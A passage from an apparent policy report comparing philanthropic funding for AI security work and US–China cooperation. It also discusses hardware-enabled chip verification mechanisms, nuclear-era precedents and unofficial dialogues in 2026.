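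If the IST grant was for AI, Tallinn's security total is about $430,000, against $2.8 million for cooperation. Including his funding for the Foundation for American Innovation raises the security figure to nearly $1.5 million. Either way, he has given more to cooperation, provided the chip hardware counts as cooperation. Some of that hardware may serve both purposes. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a further $274,000 from him for TamperSec, one of the companies in the 2024 round, for work on "AI verification and model weight protection".

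Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also took part in the 2026 round. His share of the Security Level 5 grant was $405,000, twelve times Tallinn's. The recommendations also had him giving $1.2 million to the Oxford China Policy Lab, which researches relations between the United States and China, and $465,000 to IAPS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a different process from Coefficient Giving, but because they share a donor, it isn't a wholly separate example of a funder backing both kinds of work.

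### Longview Philanthropy

Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs several funds. It reports that its public fund made a grant in 2025 to facilitate discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. It gives no amount in its summary, but the grant satisfies the cooperation half of the rule.

The evidence on security is less direct. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invited work on changes to AI chips, or to the software running on them, that would let someone check where or how the chips are used. Longview expected to award $2 million to $10 million, and named both enforcing American export controls and verifying a possible US–China treaty as uses. It later said it had helped start this field. RAND also lists Longview among donors who gave at least $100,000 in the 2025 financial year, but the gift was unrestricted,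 so RAND could have spent it on something other than AI.

Longview falls just short on a strict reading, because a call for proposals is not a grant and an unrestricted gift to RAND is not necessarily an AI grant. The table lists it as "probably" because it would be surprising if a programme of this size had produced no project relevant to export controls.

Two of Longview Philanthropy's older grants are weaker evidence than they seem. In 2024 it gave $50,000 to the Pacific Forum for US–China track 2 dialogues, but these concerned nuclear strategy. It also gave $210,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks to promote non-nuclear deterrence, but the grant's description doesn't connect that work to AI.

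Outsiders can't see most of Longview's portfolio. Its public fund raised $1.5 million in 2025, while Longview directed over $50 million in all. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund that supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview offers the full report to people considering gifts above $100,000. It says privacy lets it support confidential projects, and a track 2 dialogue could well be one. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that Longview is closing its public fund to concentrate on major donors, so even less of the portfolio will soon be public.

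### Funders with one side or neither

The Hewlett Foundation has made a clear grant on the security side. Its *Georgetown University* records $275,000 to CSET in October 2024 for one year of general support. The foundation lists both geopolitical competition and international cooperation among the subjects CSET studies, so the grant is less focused on security than CSET's name suggests, but the rule requires a separate grant for cooperation.

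Packard has the opposite record. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the meetings that Founders Pledge had recommended through FAR.AI. Packard is also a RAND client, but the content of that work is not stated. Its other AI grants focus on different topics. For instance, Packard Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* lists $200,000 to study AI's effects on democracy.

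The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, may be a better example of a one-sided funder, because AI is central to its work. The $1 million it gave in the 2024 hardware round went to universities and two nonprofit research organisations. The institute's *2024 Grants* also highlights general support for Encode, a youth group that lobbies on AI policy. These grants support verification and advocacy, and there is no clear sign of a comparable grant to a national-security institution.

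The documented AI grants of the last three funders in the table support neither kind of work. MacArthur belongs to Humanity AI, a group of foundations whose grants concern AI's effects on the public. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of technology companies, among the recipients of $500,000 each. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, funds AI research through Schmidt Sciences. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Schmidt Sciences, Packard and Tallinn joined AI companies in supporting a fund of over $10 million for research on making advanced models safe. Schmidt has long been active in American defence policy, but that doesn't show he has funded both kinds of AI work.

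Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, comes closest to a mixed portfolio outside AI. It reports that its 2024 grants for international peace and security include $700,000 to the Council on Foreign Relations and $400,000 to the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which analyses military power. It also gave $500,000 under the same programme to the Pacific Forum, the organiser of the US–China nuclear talks. None of these grants has a stated AI purpose, so the foundation does not meet the rule.

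### Older foundations and funders from effective altruism

Carnegie Corporation funds both defence experts and diplomacy under one heading, "International Peace and Security", which suggests that supporting both is ordinary practice in foreign-policy philanthropy. A foundation that has worked this way on nuclear weapons might not see a need to justify grants to a think tank and a dialogue separately.

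Tallinn, Coefficient Giving, Longview and Founders Pledge came to the subject differently. All have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good, or to the overlapping community of people worried about extreme risks from AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace that community's philanthropy to a small group of private donors and a few research institutes, which at first focused on the technical problem of keeping advanced AI aligned with human values. Its members later took up policy, including independent audits and export controls. For these funders, security institutions and dialogues were two ways for people already concerned about AI to gain access to government.

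The older foundations have put much of their AI money into other concerns, such as democracy and the public interest. This helps explain why all the documented mixed AI portfolios belong to the newer group, even though the older foundations have more experience funding both defence policy and arms control.

The two groups also share people and money. Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, led Carnegie Corporation's nuclear security grantmaking for more than a decade. His colleague Matthew Gentzel worked for the Defense Department and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Carnegie Corporation, Longview, Founders Pledge and another funder, PAX sapiens, have set up a joint fund for reducing nuclear dangers. Carnegie reports that the fund awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects chosen from nearly 500 applications. The newer funders may have learned from these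 colleagues to support security and diplomacy together, though shared staff and nuclear grants are only circumstantial evidence of that.

The newer funders also did not choose their mixed portfolios entirely independently. Moskovitz helped fund both Coefficient Giving's grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and several of these funders support the same recipients, including RAND, IST and the Simon Institute. The four similar portfolios are therefore weaker evidence that funding both kinds of work is wise than four independent decisions would be.

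## Can one grant serve both purposes?

A dual-purpose grant pays for something that could both help one state act alone and support an agreement between states. The best candidates are hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), the changes to AI chips or their software that Longview offered to fund. A government can use a HEM to catch smugglers, and two governments could use one to check on each other. Early research often helps with both, but the two uses require different designs when engineers have to decide who controls the mechanism, what it reports and how strong an attacker it must withstand.

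### Longview's request for proposals

In a request that closed on 6 June 2025, Longview Philanthropy named three uses for HEMs: export controls, a possible treaty, and protecting model weights against theft. It invited prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures, attempts to break existing hardware security, workshops, and a new organisation to build a more ambitious device called FlexHEG. Longview wanted mechanisms that could be ready within one to five years, preferably as software updates or additions to Nvidia's current chips.

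Applicants had to explain how their mechanism would support some actual or possible system of checks, but it didn't have to suit all three uses. A tool for enforcing export controls could win funding even if China would never accept it in a treaty. The request therefore served both purposes, though a grant under it could serve only one. Longview Philanthropy also suggested that the FlexHEG organisation might need $2 million to $10 million to start, the same range as the budget for the entire request, so a single decision could have directed most of the money towards international verification.

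Longview does not appear to have published a list of the winners, so outsiders can judge what it wanted from HEMs much better than what it funded. Its private fund for frontier AI had paid out $11.1 million by September 2025, and some of that may have gone to HEMs, but the public description doesn't name the recipients. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, held a workshop on verifying AI development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of the event, has Longview's logo on its cover image. Longview may have paid for the workshop through the request, but the logo doesn't establish that.

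### How a chip can prove where it is

Export officials have lacked a reliable way to find out where a chip ends up, a problem that IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* addresses. Officials can send inspectors, but a determined smuggler can fool them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men shipped the real servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. GPS doesn't help much either, because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

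The most developed alternative measures how quickly a chip can answer a message:

1. The manufacturer gives every chip its own secret cryptographic key and stores it where the owner can't easily copy it.
2. A "landmark server" at a known location sends the chip a new, unpredictable message and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the message with its key and replies. The signature shows which chip answered, and nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
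4. The server stops the timer and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
5. Servers in other places do the same. Each measurement puts the chip inside a circle, so the chip must be where the circles overlap.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal could have covered at most 1,000 km in total. Half of that was the journey back, so the chip is no more than 500 km from the server:

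maximum distance = (200 km/ms × 5 ms) ÷ 2 = 500 km

The chip is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment takes time to respond.

Suppose a company has permission to keep chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in neighbouring Singapore times their replies. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that answers in 5 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen, so the test can clear an honest owner. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip might be in China or the network might just be slow, so the result is only a reason to investigate.

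Borders make the job harder. Longview asked for accuracy of 100 to 500 km, but Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 500 km circle around it would include a lot of Chinese territory. The Center for AI Safety, which supports a bill to require checks on exported chips, says this method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 km). Placing more servers near the border would help.

A smuggler can delay a chip's replies to hide its location, but the delay looks suspicious. Making a distant chip look close is more useful to a smuggler, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private connections could do this. The 500 km limit above assumes fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the limit to 750 km. An attacker could also take over a landmark server, or extract a chip's key and put it in a device near the server. The method also misses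 diversion during shipping, because a chip can't reply while it is in a crate.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. A philanthropist could realistically pay for a prototype at those prices, but a chipmaker would still have to install it.

### Licences and proofs about workloads

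A chip's location matters most if the rule is about where chips may go. A treaty limiting the training of very powerful models would also need checks on what the chips were doing, since someone could break it using chips that never left their approved data centre.

Under offline licensing, a chip needs a cryptographically signed licence to run at full speed. Each licence covers a set number of operations, and when it runs out, the chip slows down until it receives another. An official could refuse new licences to chips that had failed a location check. US Representative Bill Foster wanted regulators to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up at all, an idea Reuters reported before he introduced any bill.

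Workload attestation lets a chip's owner prove something about a computation without revealing everything about it. For example, a company might prove that it trained a model with less than a set amount of computing power while keeping the model and its data secret. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes hardware that could also confirm that a model had passed a safety evaluation.

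Most of the mechanisms in Longview's request have plausible uses on both sides:

| Mechanism | Use by one state | Use in an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Find chips that have left an approved country | Check that declared chips stay in declared data centres |
| Offline licensing | Refuse licences to smuggled chips | Make very large training runs depend on both states' approval |
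| Workload attestation | Check that foreign customers are not doing prohibited work | Prove that training stayed under an agreed limit |
| Limits on data leaving a server | Stop spies from copying model weights | Limit how many chips can work together on one model |
| Power and other physical sensors | Back up checks on exported chips | Distinguish training from ordinary use without reading the data |

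The table shows what an engineer could build from the same basic technology. It doesn't follow that one finished product would satisfy both users.

### Where the two uses part

Nvidia already runs a location system for AI chips from one country. Its tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as optional software, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool verifies the chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

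In this system, an American company writes the software and an American agency audits the results. That is acceptable for export controls, because the United States is enforcing its own rules. In a treaty with China, neither government would want the other to have sole control of the system. A government that controlled the licensing keys could slow the other's chips in a crisis, and one that controlled the landmark servers could invent or hide violations. The two governments would need to share control or give it to an institution they both trusted.

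Governments in a treaty would also need to agree on what information leaves the data centre. A neocloud accepts Nvidia's conditions because it wants to buy or keep using the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location reports can even benefit an honest owner by helping it show that its chips have not gone to a restricted buyer. A government that joined a treaty would be accepting checks on its own most sensitive facilities, including some that worked for its army. It would want to review each report to make sure it contained only the agreed information. Longview asked for strong privacy protections partly for this reason. For export controls, it wanted a chip to reveal which country it was in but not its exact location.

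Trust in the chip itself is probably harder to establish. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over the security of the H20 chip it was selling in China. The regulators cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia could track its chips and disable them remotely, and noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking. They may also have had commercial or political motives, but the worry is reasonable for a state that depends on a rival's hardware.

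The bill that alarmed them is the Chip Security Act, which Foster and a Republican colleague introduced in May 2025. The Center for AI Safety says the bill forbids kill switches and "geofencing", which would stop a chip working outside an approved area. But the clause the Center quotes only rules out reading the bill as *requiring* such a mechanism. A Chinese official could fairly point out that this doesn't stop Nvidia or a later administration from adding one.

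Even a promise not to add a backdoor would be hard to check, because an AI chip has billions of tiny parts and a hidden flaw could enter during design or manufacture. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and proposes several layers of checks and neutral bodies to carry them out. Longview recognised that backdoors could prevent people from trusting HEMs. It offered to consider surveys and position papers on them, but did not make finding them a priority. That choice makes sense if the main user is an American official who trusts Nvidia, but it leaves out one of the biggest problems for a treaty with China.

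The mechanisms also have to withstand different opponents. Longview's request borrows a classification with three kinds of adversary:

- A minimal adversary, such as an ordinary company, isn't looking for ways to break the rules.
- A covert adversary will cheat if it expects to get away with it, but is very worried about being caught.
- An overt adversary, such as a hostile state, will break the rules openly.

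Longview thought HEMs were unnecessary for the first and probably could not stop the last. It saw covert adversaries as the "sweet spot" because a good chance of detection might deter them.

A neocloud in Malaysia fits this description well. If it diverts chips and Nvidia notices, it could lose its supply. A Chinese laboratory that already has the chips may care much less about detection. It can also disconnect the chips from the internet or take them apart. Export controls can still work against the supplier even if they can't restrain the final user.

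If a rival state valued a treaty and did not want to be the one to wreck it, the treaty could turn that state into a covert adversary, with incentives that a HEM could influence. But the state would also have intelligence agencies, expert chip engineers and full control of the building that houses the chips. Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that reports from trusted chips would probably not be enough on their own against such an opponent. They favoured adding outside measurements, for example of a data centre's power use, which are cruder but don't depend on the chip's reports being accurate.

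### FlexHEG and shared control

"FlexHEG" stands for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee. Its designers started from the treaty problem, which makes it a useful contrast with Nvidia's tool. In 2024, Tallinn and two other donors supported a $4.1 million round for this family of devices.

A FlexHEG would put a small secure processor next to an AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Every instruction would pass through the secure processor before reaching the AI chip. The secure processor would check the work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and block anything that broke them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would disable the chip. A separate power source would keep the protection running even if the owner unplugged the machine.

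The parties could change the rules later through what the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls a "multilateral cryptographically secure input channel". The device might accept a new rule only if both the American and Chinese governments had signed it. Most information would flow from the rule-makers to the device, and the owner would have to approve any data that left the chip.

This is almost the reverse of location tracking. Nvidia's system collects reports from chips so that officials can look for violations, whereas a FlexHEG would enforce the rules on the spot, so the parties would not need to know where it was. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hoped that FlexHEGs would remove the need for central registers of chips, location checks and human inspections. Avellar and Grunewald, by contrast, recommend a central register to make location checks more reliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International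 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) agrees that a strong FlexHEG would make location verification unnecessary, though it could easily verify location too.

A government could still use FlexHEGs unilaterally. If the US government held the only key, it could sell chips abroad and decide exactly what foreign customers could do with them. That would give it much more power over exported chips than Fleet Intelligence does. Whether a FlexHEG serves cooperation depends on how its makers distribute the keys, and a grant for a better enclosure or secure processor doesn't determine that.

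The designers planned to publish their work so that each side could inspect it, and the 2024 round generally required grantees to release their designs as open source. The round allowed exceptions for parts that detect tampering, because publication might help attackers defeat them. But a suspicious government would especially want to inspect the part that can disable its chips, and might refuse the device if that part were secret. The government would also have to check that the factory had built the published design without adding anything.

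Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so FlexHEGs don't have to be impossible to break. The aim is to make each attack slow, expensive and likely to fail. A state that needed 20,000 chips would then gain little from breaking into one in a laboratory.

### What was ready by late 2026

Location verification had advanced furthest. The 2025 paper on international agreements estimated that ping-based tracking would take two to four years. By the end of November 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and used communication delays as part of its checks. This is quick progress, but it shows only that the method works at scale with customers who have reason to cooperate. A treaty would need much better protection against attacks by states.

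Congress may increase demand for it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026, and in November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose between tracking and other methods, such as periodic inspections (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

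Workload attestation was less advanced. At the May 2026 workshop, researchers thought current methods could prove which version of a model was running. Anthropic had promised to build a prototype that could tie a model's outputs to a particular set of weights. Companies have commercial reasons to want this, such as showing customers that nobody has tampered with a model. Proofs about training, which a limit on new models would need, were still mainly a subject for future research. One obstacle is that the secure modes of existing chips don't usually work well for the largest models. Cryptographic proofs require less trust in the hardware, but they have historically taken far longer than the computation they describe. Researchers have narrowed that gap in the past two years.

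Offline licensing seems to have stayed at the design stage. In 2025 Longview was still asking whether it would work on current Nvidia chips and how to store the keys safely.

FlexHEGs remained a set of components and prototypes. The 2024 round aimed to take parts from early research or laboratory tests to working demonstrations within a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Amodo Design and Worcester Polytechnic Institute among the round's recipients. By May 2026 Amodo was hiring engineers to build prototypes of verification systems. A researcher at Worcester Polytechnic presented ways to detect tampering. Neither shows that a complete FlexHEG exists. A complete one may also require new chips, which would add years.

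Location software, the less controversial half of the technology, has therefore reached the market first. Nvidia can install it because the company controls its own products and its government wants the checks. Shared control has no comparable customer until two governments decide to negotiate, so companies have little reason to build it and philanthropy may matter more. Location software could still help a later agreement by giving engineers experience with keys, servers and attempts to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald give this reason for testing verification on export controls first.

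### A defence think tank and the other side's experts

RAND was also recruiting people in 2026 to build verification prototypes, and one of its researchers proposed a way to check a data centre's activity without replacing its hardware. So a large security institution can do technical work that an agreement would need. The CNAS working group on military AI is an older, much cheaper example of cooperative work at a security institution, though it produced no technology.

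In September 2021, Open Philanthropy granted $101,187 for the group's American, Russian, Chinese and European members to study confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to avoid miscalculation and conflict. Examples include hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. For military AI, states might agree to mark autonomous vehicles clearly or keep them away from each other's forces, so that a malfunction doesn't look like an attack.

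The recipient advises the American defence establishment, but the project was aimed at cooperation. It could also have had a security benefit, since American participants might have learned how Russian and Chinese experts thought about these weapons. This is a looser kind of dual purpose than a HEM has, because any advantage to one state acting alone would have been a by-product of the working group's conversation, whereas either user of a HEM could adapt the same technology.

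Open Philanthropy's description gives the group's plan but no results, so it is unclear what the group achieved or even how often it met. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine about five months after the grant, which must have made it harder to keep Russian experts involved. There is no known link between the grant and the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, though such a group might have discussed a measure like this. The 18-month grant would have ended around March 2023.

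## Do the two kinds of work help or hinder each other?

It is unclear what the CNAS working group achieved, but an earlier case, the Nunn–Lugar programme, is much better documented. Foundations paid security experts, and the result was cooperation with an old enemy. Open Philanthropy has cited this case as an inspiration for its own AI grants.

### The Nunn–Lugar programme

When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 tonnes of fissile material. More than a million people worked at its nuclear facilities, and many were short of money. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, pointed out that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, they could lose control of as many as 250.

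The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on preventing proliferation. According to Open Philanthropy, the task force produced a study by Ash Carter, a future Secretary of Defense, and several colleagues. Shortly before they published it, Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later said that the study had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within about a month. Carter helped the senators' aides draft the bill.

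The resulting law provided hundreds of millions of dollars and technical help for former Soviet states to dismantle weapons and secure nuclear material. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles. Barack Obama called it one of America's "smartest and most successful national security programs", even though it paid for cooperation with the country's former rival.

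The foundations probably deserve only part of the credit. Carter later wrote that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. The study may have improved the programme or sped up its creation, but Congress might have passed something like it anyway.

The politics were also unusually favourable, because the Soviet state was collapsing and its successors needed the money. Cooperation had been much harder while the two countries were rivals. The United States abandoned the SALT II arms treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the 1986 Reykjavik summit broke down over one side's security programme, Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences.

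Open Philanthropy uses Nunn–Lugar only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. It says it is not suggesting that AI risks resemble those of stray nuclear weapons, or that "aggressive AI arms control measures" should be an urgent priority. The case does support the narrower point that legislators may find it easier to back cooperation with a rival if defence experts designed it.

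### Expertise, leverage and misjudgement

Security experts can also help work out what is safe to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union, because both countries would be safer if neither had an accidental explosion. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, but only someone who knew those secrets could be sure of that. The two countries later worked together to test ways of checking nuclear limits, which helped arms control negotiations.

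People with negotiating experience can still be sceptical of treaties, though. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at a Brookings event in October 2026 whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said the short answer was no, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

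Security work can also help by creating leverage. If China wants American chips, the United States could offer to relax its controls in return for a commitment on AI safety. But if Washington is unwilling to make that trade, the controls may slow China down but can't win a concession. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

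China must also want what the United States is withholding, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that chips licensed for sale to China were still not moving. China also needs American help less as its own models improve. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. But the Chinese government reacted angrily when Washington restricted remote access to chips in November, which suggests that it valued the access.

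The third argument is that dialogue prevents the kind of misjudgement that makes security policy dangerous. Founders Pledge gives a Cold War example. After the Nixon administration publicly renounced biological weapons, the Soviets assumed the renunciation was a trick and kept running the largest biological weapons programme in history to compete with a US programme that no longer existed.

This example also shows the limits of dialogue, since the Soviets had heard the American promise and didn't believe it. An American and a Chinese scientist might talk frankly about AI while their governments still assume the worst of each other. Dialogue is therefore more useful when there is a way to check what each side says, such as the hardware that Longview and Tallinn have supported.

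### How security work could discredit the talks

The Chinese government's response is the clearest evidence that export controls hinder cooperation. On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington filed its rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls and stretching the idea of national security. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead.

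A trade ministry would object to a restriction like this whatever its effect on diplomacy. The same ministry had made a similar complaint in June, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). But in November the spokesperson added that the American measures departed from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi. Treating chip controls as a breach of that agreement could make it harder for Chinese officials to defend further talks. The ministry still said it wanted to return to "consultation and cooperation".

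Controls could also weaken the people in Beijing who favour caution. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, described a Chinese elite divided over whether to restrain AI development. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, and Xue Lan, who led the state's expert committee on AI governance, had both warned that reckless development could threaten humanity. The science minister, Yin Hejun, opposed restraint, as did Zhu Songchun, who directed a state-backed programme to build very advanced AI.

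Brakel thought the cautious side was winning at the time. Xi had sent Yao a letter praising his work and raised AI risk at a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Brakel wanted Western governments to strengthen that side by keeping China in technical meetings. If American politicians instead describe AI as a race against an enemy, Yao's opponents can argue that China would be foolish to slow down. Brakel was director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so he had reason to be hopeful about cooperation. His account is also two years old, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that talk of a race could do damage even if export rules stayed the same.

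People who defend dialogue can also undermine it by trying to win over security officials. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, is one of the former officials who have defended talks as a source of insight into Chinese AI. In July 2026, Chow reports, Chu asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. That argument is effective in Washington, but a Chinese security official who read it might well tell Chinese participants to say less or not to go.

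### How unofficial talks are supposed to work

Participants in track 2 talks are supposed to take what they learn back to their governments. Founders Pledge expects several other benefits. Scientists can work together on specific problems, such as how to test a model, and raise dangers that busy officials have neglected. The relationships may survive a change of government, and in a crisis they offer another way to communicate.

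Unofficial work sometimes leads to official agreements. Founders Pledge credits the Pugwash conferences with treaties including the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But it also asks how much it matters whether track 2 talks ever become official. A dialogue that mainly corrects false beliefs could succeed without producing a treaty.

Founders Pledge considers three main risks:

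- **Bad faith.** Participants might lie or spy for their governments, and a host government might arrest a visitor on false charges. Organisers can meet in a third country, brief people beforehand on what not to reveal, and discuss afterwards how much to believe. They can also ask for evidence and check claims against other sources.
- **A faster race.** News of a rival's progress might persuade a government to spend more on AI. Besides its argument about worst-case planning, Founders Pledge replies that both governments already know AI is important.
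- **Slower progress on useful defences.** Less competition might delay technologies that would make war less destructive. Founders Pledge thinks competition is more likely to make future wars worse and to cause accidents.

The answer about bad faith is the most practical, although a meeting in a third country doesn't protect Chinese participants after they go home. The reply about a faster race is less convincing because, although both governments know that AI matters, a dialogue could reveal something more specific, such as that a laboratory has solved a problem its rivals thought impossible. Knowing that it can be done may help others to do it. Organisers can reduce this danger by choosing safer subjects, but then the participants may learn less about each other.

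Founders Pledge also worries that unofficial talks might "short circuit" official negotiations, for instance if a delegation heard one position from the other country's officials and another from its experts. In China, however, unofficial contact may depend on official approval. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October 2026 that official dialogue mattered because it brought support from Beijing. If he is right, official talks can create room for unofficial ones, as well as the reverse.

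### What the International Dialogues on AI Safety produced

The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 and have produced joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists. According to Founders Pledge, scientists from the United States, China, Britain, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere met in Venice and then signed a statement stressing the need for AI safety authorities. Participants at the meeting also identified verification research as a possible area for cooperation.

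Prominent scientists from rival countries can agree on a text, but it is harder to show that their texts influenced official talks. The American and Chinese governments took up related subjects in 2026, including tests of advanced models and warnings about incidents, but they had other reasons. Chow reports that senior people in both countries became more worried about AI after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April, because the model had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

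The similarity between the scientists' concerns and the official agenda is only weak evidence that the dialogues had influence. Better evidence would be an official who cited one of the statements, or a participant who had briefed a delegation and could show what changed as a result. Such evidence may be rare even if the dialogues work well, because privacy is part of their appeal to governments, so its absence is only weak evidence against influence.

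The Venice meeting is easier to connect to later research. Bucknall and colleagues cite it in their April 2025 paper as a reason for studying verification. Two of them worked at the Safe AI Forum, so the idea had not spread far.

### Which safety research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which parts of technical AI safety research would be least risky for rival states to work on together. They used four criteria:

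1. Could the work advance the most powerful AI systems everywhere, including in dangerous ways?
2. Could it help a rival more than it helps one's own side?
3. Could it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks?
4. Could it give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

They applied these criteria to four areas and judged two of them less difficult.

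| Area | Possible joint project | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about secret hardware, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Less difficult |
| Protocols and best practices | Agree what counts as an AI incident | A state pushes standards that favour its own companies | Less difficult |
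| Infrastructure | Build a shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build harmful systems | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | A partner learns how to get more out of its own models, or learns about the targets | More difficult |

Verification did well because checking a claim about a system doesn't usually make the system more capable. Developers can build a tool that measures the size of a training run without learning anything about how to train a better model. Joint work could also make each side more willing to trust the finished tool. The partners could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws in it, which would make backdoors harder to hide.

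Protocols did well because they mostly record what both sides already know. The states could agree on when a developer should report an incident without showing each other their models.

These are broad judgements, and the details of a project can matter more than its category. Developing a hardware check might require close knowledge of secret chip designs. Testing whether a model produces biased answers is a kind of evaluation, but it reveals little of military value. Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate how likely any of these harms are. They also did not consider which area would bring the greatest benefits, so a safe project could still be fairly useless.

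Researchers from both kinds of institution wrote the paper together. They included people from RAND, the Safe AI Forum, the Carnegie Endowment and IAPS. Coefficient Giving has given money to all four organizations, though that doesn't mean it paid for the paper. The security researchers could point out what a government would refuse to share, which makes the conclusions more useful to people planning a dialogue.

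### The talks and the chip rule in 2026

In 2026 the American government pursued both approaches at once, which makes the year a rough test of whether one undermines the other:

- **May.** Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing. They agreed to a new round of official talks on AI safety but signed nothing.
- **September.** Teams from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later their governments announced the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents.
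- **16 November.** The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
- **17 November.** China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.
- **19 November.** The rule took effect, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.
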